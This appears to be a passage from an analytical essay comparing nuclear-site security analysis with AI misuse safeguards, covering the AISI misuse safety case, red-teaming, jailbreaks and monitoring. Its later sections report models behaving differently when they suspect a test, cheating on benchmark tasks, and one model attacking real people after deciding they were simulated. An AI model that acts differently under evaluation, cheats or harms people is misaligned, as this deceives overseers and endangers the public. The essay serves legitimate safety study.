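An intruder who survives a failed attack on a nuclear site is usually arrested. The Y-12 activists got further than anyone expected and still went to prison. Analysts can therefore assume that an intruder gets only one attempt. If a site's probability of interruption, P(I), is 0.79 and its guards always defeat the intruders they interrupt, a determined intruder has about a 21 percent chance of success.

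A banned misuser may be able to open another account. If he makes five independent attempts, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 70 percent. To hold that chance to 10 percent, the developer would need a P(I) of about 0.98 on each attempt.

Assuming that attempts are independent could overstate the risk, because the developer may learn from each attempt and recognize the next one sooner. It could also understate the risk, because the adversary keeps the answers he already has. If he has 20 of the 40 answers when he opens a new account, a flag is timely on only ten of the remaining requests, and P(I) falls to 0.40. A score for one account is therefore a poor measure of the risk from one person, unless the developer also measures how hard it is to come back after a ban.

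### The British safety case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has helped develop a method that includes the effort a misuser needs to regain access after losing it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the method for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example's main claim is that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a set threshold.

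The attacker is a novice acting alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if he spends more than two weeks on it. Most developers' policies lack a short threat statement like this, although this one leaves out groups and experts.

#### Measuring the effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a novice would need. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the same model would be without safeguards, and plots a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

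Account bans would make this hard to measure, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time testing anything else. So the testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them whenever they would have lost one and adds time to their score. A separate team tests the identity checks to find out how much time to add. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer combines the curves and extends them to periods longer than anyone tested.

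#### From effort to risk

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take him *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards for all of them takes a further *E*(*r*) days. The model assumes he is then exactly as likely to succeed as he would have been without the safeguards, only later:

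p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*)

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, *a*, times the damage from a success, *D*, times the average chance of success. That average depends on how long novices are willing to keep going, which the model describes with a distribution *f*(*t*):

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ p(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In a hypothetical example, ten novices make an attempt each year. Each has a 1 percent chance of success if he completes the necessary work, and none otherwise. With an unguarded assistant, the work takes 200 requests at two a day, or 100 days. If the assistant has safeguards, evading them adds 60 days.

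| | Days of work needed | Novices who would persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 160 | 10% | 0.01 |

The assistant adds 0.045 successes a year without safeguards, or one every 22 years, and 0.005 with them, or one every 200 years. But if 20 percent of novices, rather than 10 percent, would persist for 160 days, the added risk triples. The red team can measure the 60 days, but the persistence figure has to come from expert judgement because nobody can measure how long people planning a catastrophe would persist.

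#### How it compares with EASI

| Step | EASI | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whoever the analyst's inputs describe, normally the DBT | A novice acting alone |
| Delay | Task times from barrier tests | Red-team hours needed to get requests answered |
| Detection | P(D) at each sensor | No separate term; being caught costs the misuser time |
| Response | Minutes until guards arrive | Up to a month to fix safeguards or restrict access |
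| Result | P(I) for one attack on one route | Expected extra harm per year from all attempts |

In EASI, delay is useful only if it gives guards time to arrive. In the safety case, delay works by making attackers give up, even if nobody detects them. That is closer to deterrence, which nuclear analysts usually leave out of their scores. A novice may well give up after months of frustration, but a state programme would not, so the method suits the attacker that Clymer and colleagues chose and would be much weaker against attackers at the top of RAND's scale.

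The safety case also includes the number of attempts per year, which a DBT leaves out. This makes it possible to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, but it also introduces the same kind of guesswork that has produced widely different estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism.

#### The assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative:

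- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
- They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

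The last of these excludes the misuser who sends all 40 requests at once. That is reasonable if each answer leads to days of laboratory work, but not if the misuser needs only the answers. The fixed number of attempts is also doubtful, because an assistant that makes a project look easy could tempt people who would otherwise never have started. A developer could allow for this by entering a higher number, but would have to guess how much higher.

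Independence fails when one person finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its rules, and shares it. Clymer and colleagues worry most about a universal jailbreak, which would work on any question. They give the developer a plan for responding to one instead of trying to fit it into the averages.

#### Responding after release

The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is in use, and lets testers look for jailbreaks wherever novices might find them. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

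To check whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing while novices were partway through their attempts. With their example inputs, the yearly rate of harm took three months to cross the threshold, so the developer would have two months to spare. Analysts of physical protection calculate the same kind of margin when they subtract the guards' response time from the time intruders still need to finish.

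The similarity has limits. Guards try to stop the particular person on the fence, whereas the developer would still meet its target if a few novices finished during the month, because the target is an average over the year. An American reactor operator must be able to stop the DBT attackers at all times, so it couldn't use a yearly average to justify a temporary lapse.

The one-month figure is also arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge in the safety case. A harm that takes only days would need a much faster response, which they leave as an open problem. The only evidence in their example that the developer would act within a month is the developer's own policy, and policies can fail in practice, as Y-12's procedures for broken cameras did. Clymer and colleagues suggest practice drills, which a developer could use to time its response much as a nuclear site times its guards, but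 a drill can't show whether managers would cut off paying customers because a forecast had risen.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several possible approaches. A developer could instead show that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or rely on society becoming better at withstanding the harm.

### Red teams and mock attacks

Red-teaming tests AI safeguards much as force-on-force exercises test guards, with some clear advantages. The NRC will test each plant once every three years, while testers can attack a model every day and run thousands of automated attacks overnight. They also attack the real safeguards, so no referee has to judge the effects of a simulated explosion. And a developer can learn more from a curve of effort against results than from a grade of "effective" or "marginal", because the curve shows how much stronger the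 safeguards would have to become.

Running many tests can lead to overconfidence. A run of 299 tests without a failure supports a success rate of at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence, and about 30,000 would support 0.9999. An automated system could easily run that many. But if all 30,000 are variations on the same dozen methods, they show only that the safeguards resist those dozen. Two exercises at one nuclear plant likewise test only the methods used in them.

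Test results also go out of date faster for AI safeguards than for a nuclear site, whose walls change little in a year. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Its attackers improve quickly too, and a method that one of them finds can reach the rest within hours. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release. They also keep the red team's successful attacks out of the training data, except through the same routine fixes that real attacks would trigger. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping the red team in particular, much as staff at nuclear plants can learn what inspectors look for.

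Tests of AI safeguards and of nuclear plant security both depend on attackers who want to win. In the safety case, the contractors own no shares in the developer and earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, and it pays members of the public only if they succeed. After 2028, the NRC may require plants to supply their own mock attackers, who could have less incentive to win.

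Clymer and colleagues also give testers advantages over real attackers. Testers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice needs answers in a useful order. They also know at least as much about the safeguards as the novice would. Nuclear analysts similarly assume a well-informed intruder. But Clymer and colleagues warn that tests that are too conservative will raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

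### When the model recognizes the test

Guards behave differently when they know an exercise is coming, and AI models may too. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it could do otherwise. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

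A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. A guard who wonders whether every alarm is a drill might still answer them all properly. But if suspicion does change a model's behaviour, tests could greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases but only 10 percent of real work, it will misbehave in 0.8 percent of test cases and 18 percent of real work.

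Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The study took a few days and covered one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a test score can be wrong by a factor of about five.

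Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 percent of transcripts, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the choices changed or in which direction, which an analyst would need to know to correct the score.

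Testers can't rely on discarding the cases in which a model mentions a test, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness in early versions of that model that it doubted its tests could reveal much about alignment without substantial further work.

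One answer is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that four earlier models could not reliably tell apart from records of real use. The 96 percent figure came later and from a stronger model, so testers will have to repeat the comparison for each new model. Two other Claude models did not spontaneously attempt to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI said it could not rule out that test awareness affected the result.

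Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones, which deserve less weight if the model recognized the test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own security tests, an earlier model called Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend counting misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. That seems right, since a model this wrong about what is real could make the same mistake in deployment.

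This matters more for AI agents than for misusers, because the 96 percent figure comes from a test of the model's own conduct, and a model's suspicions don't affect how long an identity check takes. But the misuse safety case includes the claim that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues supported this claim partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That reason has since weakened. Their other reason, that a model with bad aims would be unlikely to aim to help novices cause mass harm, has held up better.

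For an AI agent, the probability of detection, P(D), may also fall. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This year's calculation should therefore not use a P(D) measured on last year's model.

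### Whether the nuclear analogy holds

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, argue for defence in depth. They start from the NRC's definition, under which an operator must not rely on a single layer, "no matter how robust". They think the principle suits technologies such as advanced AI, which are complex, damaging when they fail and exposed to uncertain threats.

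Their opening example is a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms, and only the last one held. The accident is a good reason to have four mechanisms, but it is also a reason not to multiply their failure rates together to estimate the chance that all four fail, since a single event defeated three of them. A developer whose refusals, filters and monitors all come from similar models could likewise lose several layers to one cause.

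Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity to nuclear power as a detailed model because it has more material that developers can use. This makes sense for stolen weights, where the attacks are ordinary hacking. For misuse, developers can also learn from nuclear protection to routinely ask whether an alarm would come early enough for anyone to act on it, which a list of security measures doesn't address.

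A common objection is that AI can fail in too many ways to list. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models have uses and risks that are "difficult to identify in full". Missing routes are already the most serious weakness of path analysis, and the problem is worse for AI because an analyst can walk around a reactor's walls but can't check everything a person might ask a model to do.

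The objection is decisive against any single score for "AI risk", but weaker against a score for one harm and one kind of attacker, which is all a nuclear score covers. Clymer and colleagues agree that a harm with many routes is difficult to test, and suggest choosing test requests that are especially easy, or especially close to innocent ones. If misusers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the rest answered either. This applies the weakest-path idea without a diagram, and works only if the experts can tell which requests are easiest. For failures that nobody has thought of, Ee and colleagues recommend organizing some defences by function instead of by threat. A good example is the ability to shut a model down quickly, which doesn't depend on a correct list of threats, though somebody still has to notice that something is wrong.

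Other AI safety researchers doubt that safety engineering fits a problem that involves an adversary. Safety engineers mostly work on complicated machines made of parts they understand, and try to keep failure rates low. AI developers face people, and perhaps models, that try to defeat the safeguards, and nobody fully understands the central component of their systems.

The first half of this objection applies more to borrowing from reactor safety than from nuclear security. Sandia's methods were developed because attackers choose their routes, so they already do not assume that failures are random. The second half is harder to answer, because a tester can measure how long a door delays an attacker and expect the result to hold next month, but no one can promise the same for a test of an AI model's refusals. The sceptics suggest that protection against insiders is a closer model for AI systems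 that might misbehave, and they are probably right. But the IAEA accepts that routes and timings may be useless against insiders, so the analogy gives developers less to calculate with where they have the most to worry about.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the opposite objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They want AI developers to borrow more from safety engineering, and to do it properly, though they note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. British regulators introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. In that tradition, the argument begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

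Their criticism also applies to path analysis if a developer uses it only to score the safeguards around a finished model. Nuclear designers can also reduce the amount of dangerous material on the site. A developer could similarly try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. Clymer and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how well this works, partly because much of that knowledge has legitimate uses. Where it works, it reduces the harm a misuser can do, however many accounts he opens, without requiring the developer to catch him in time.
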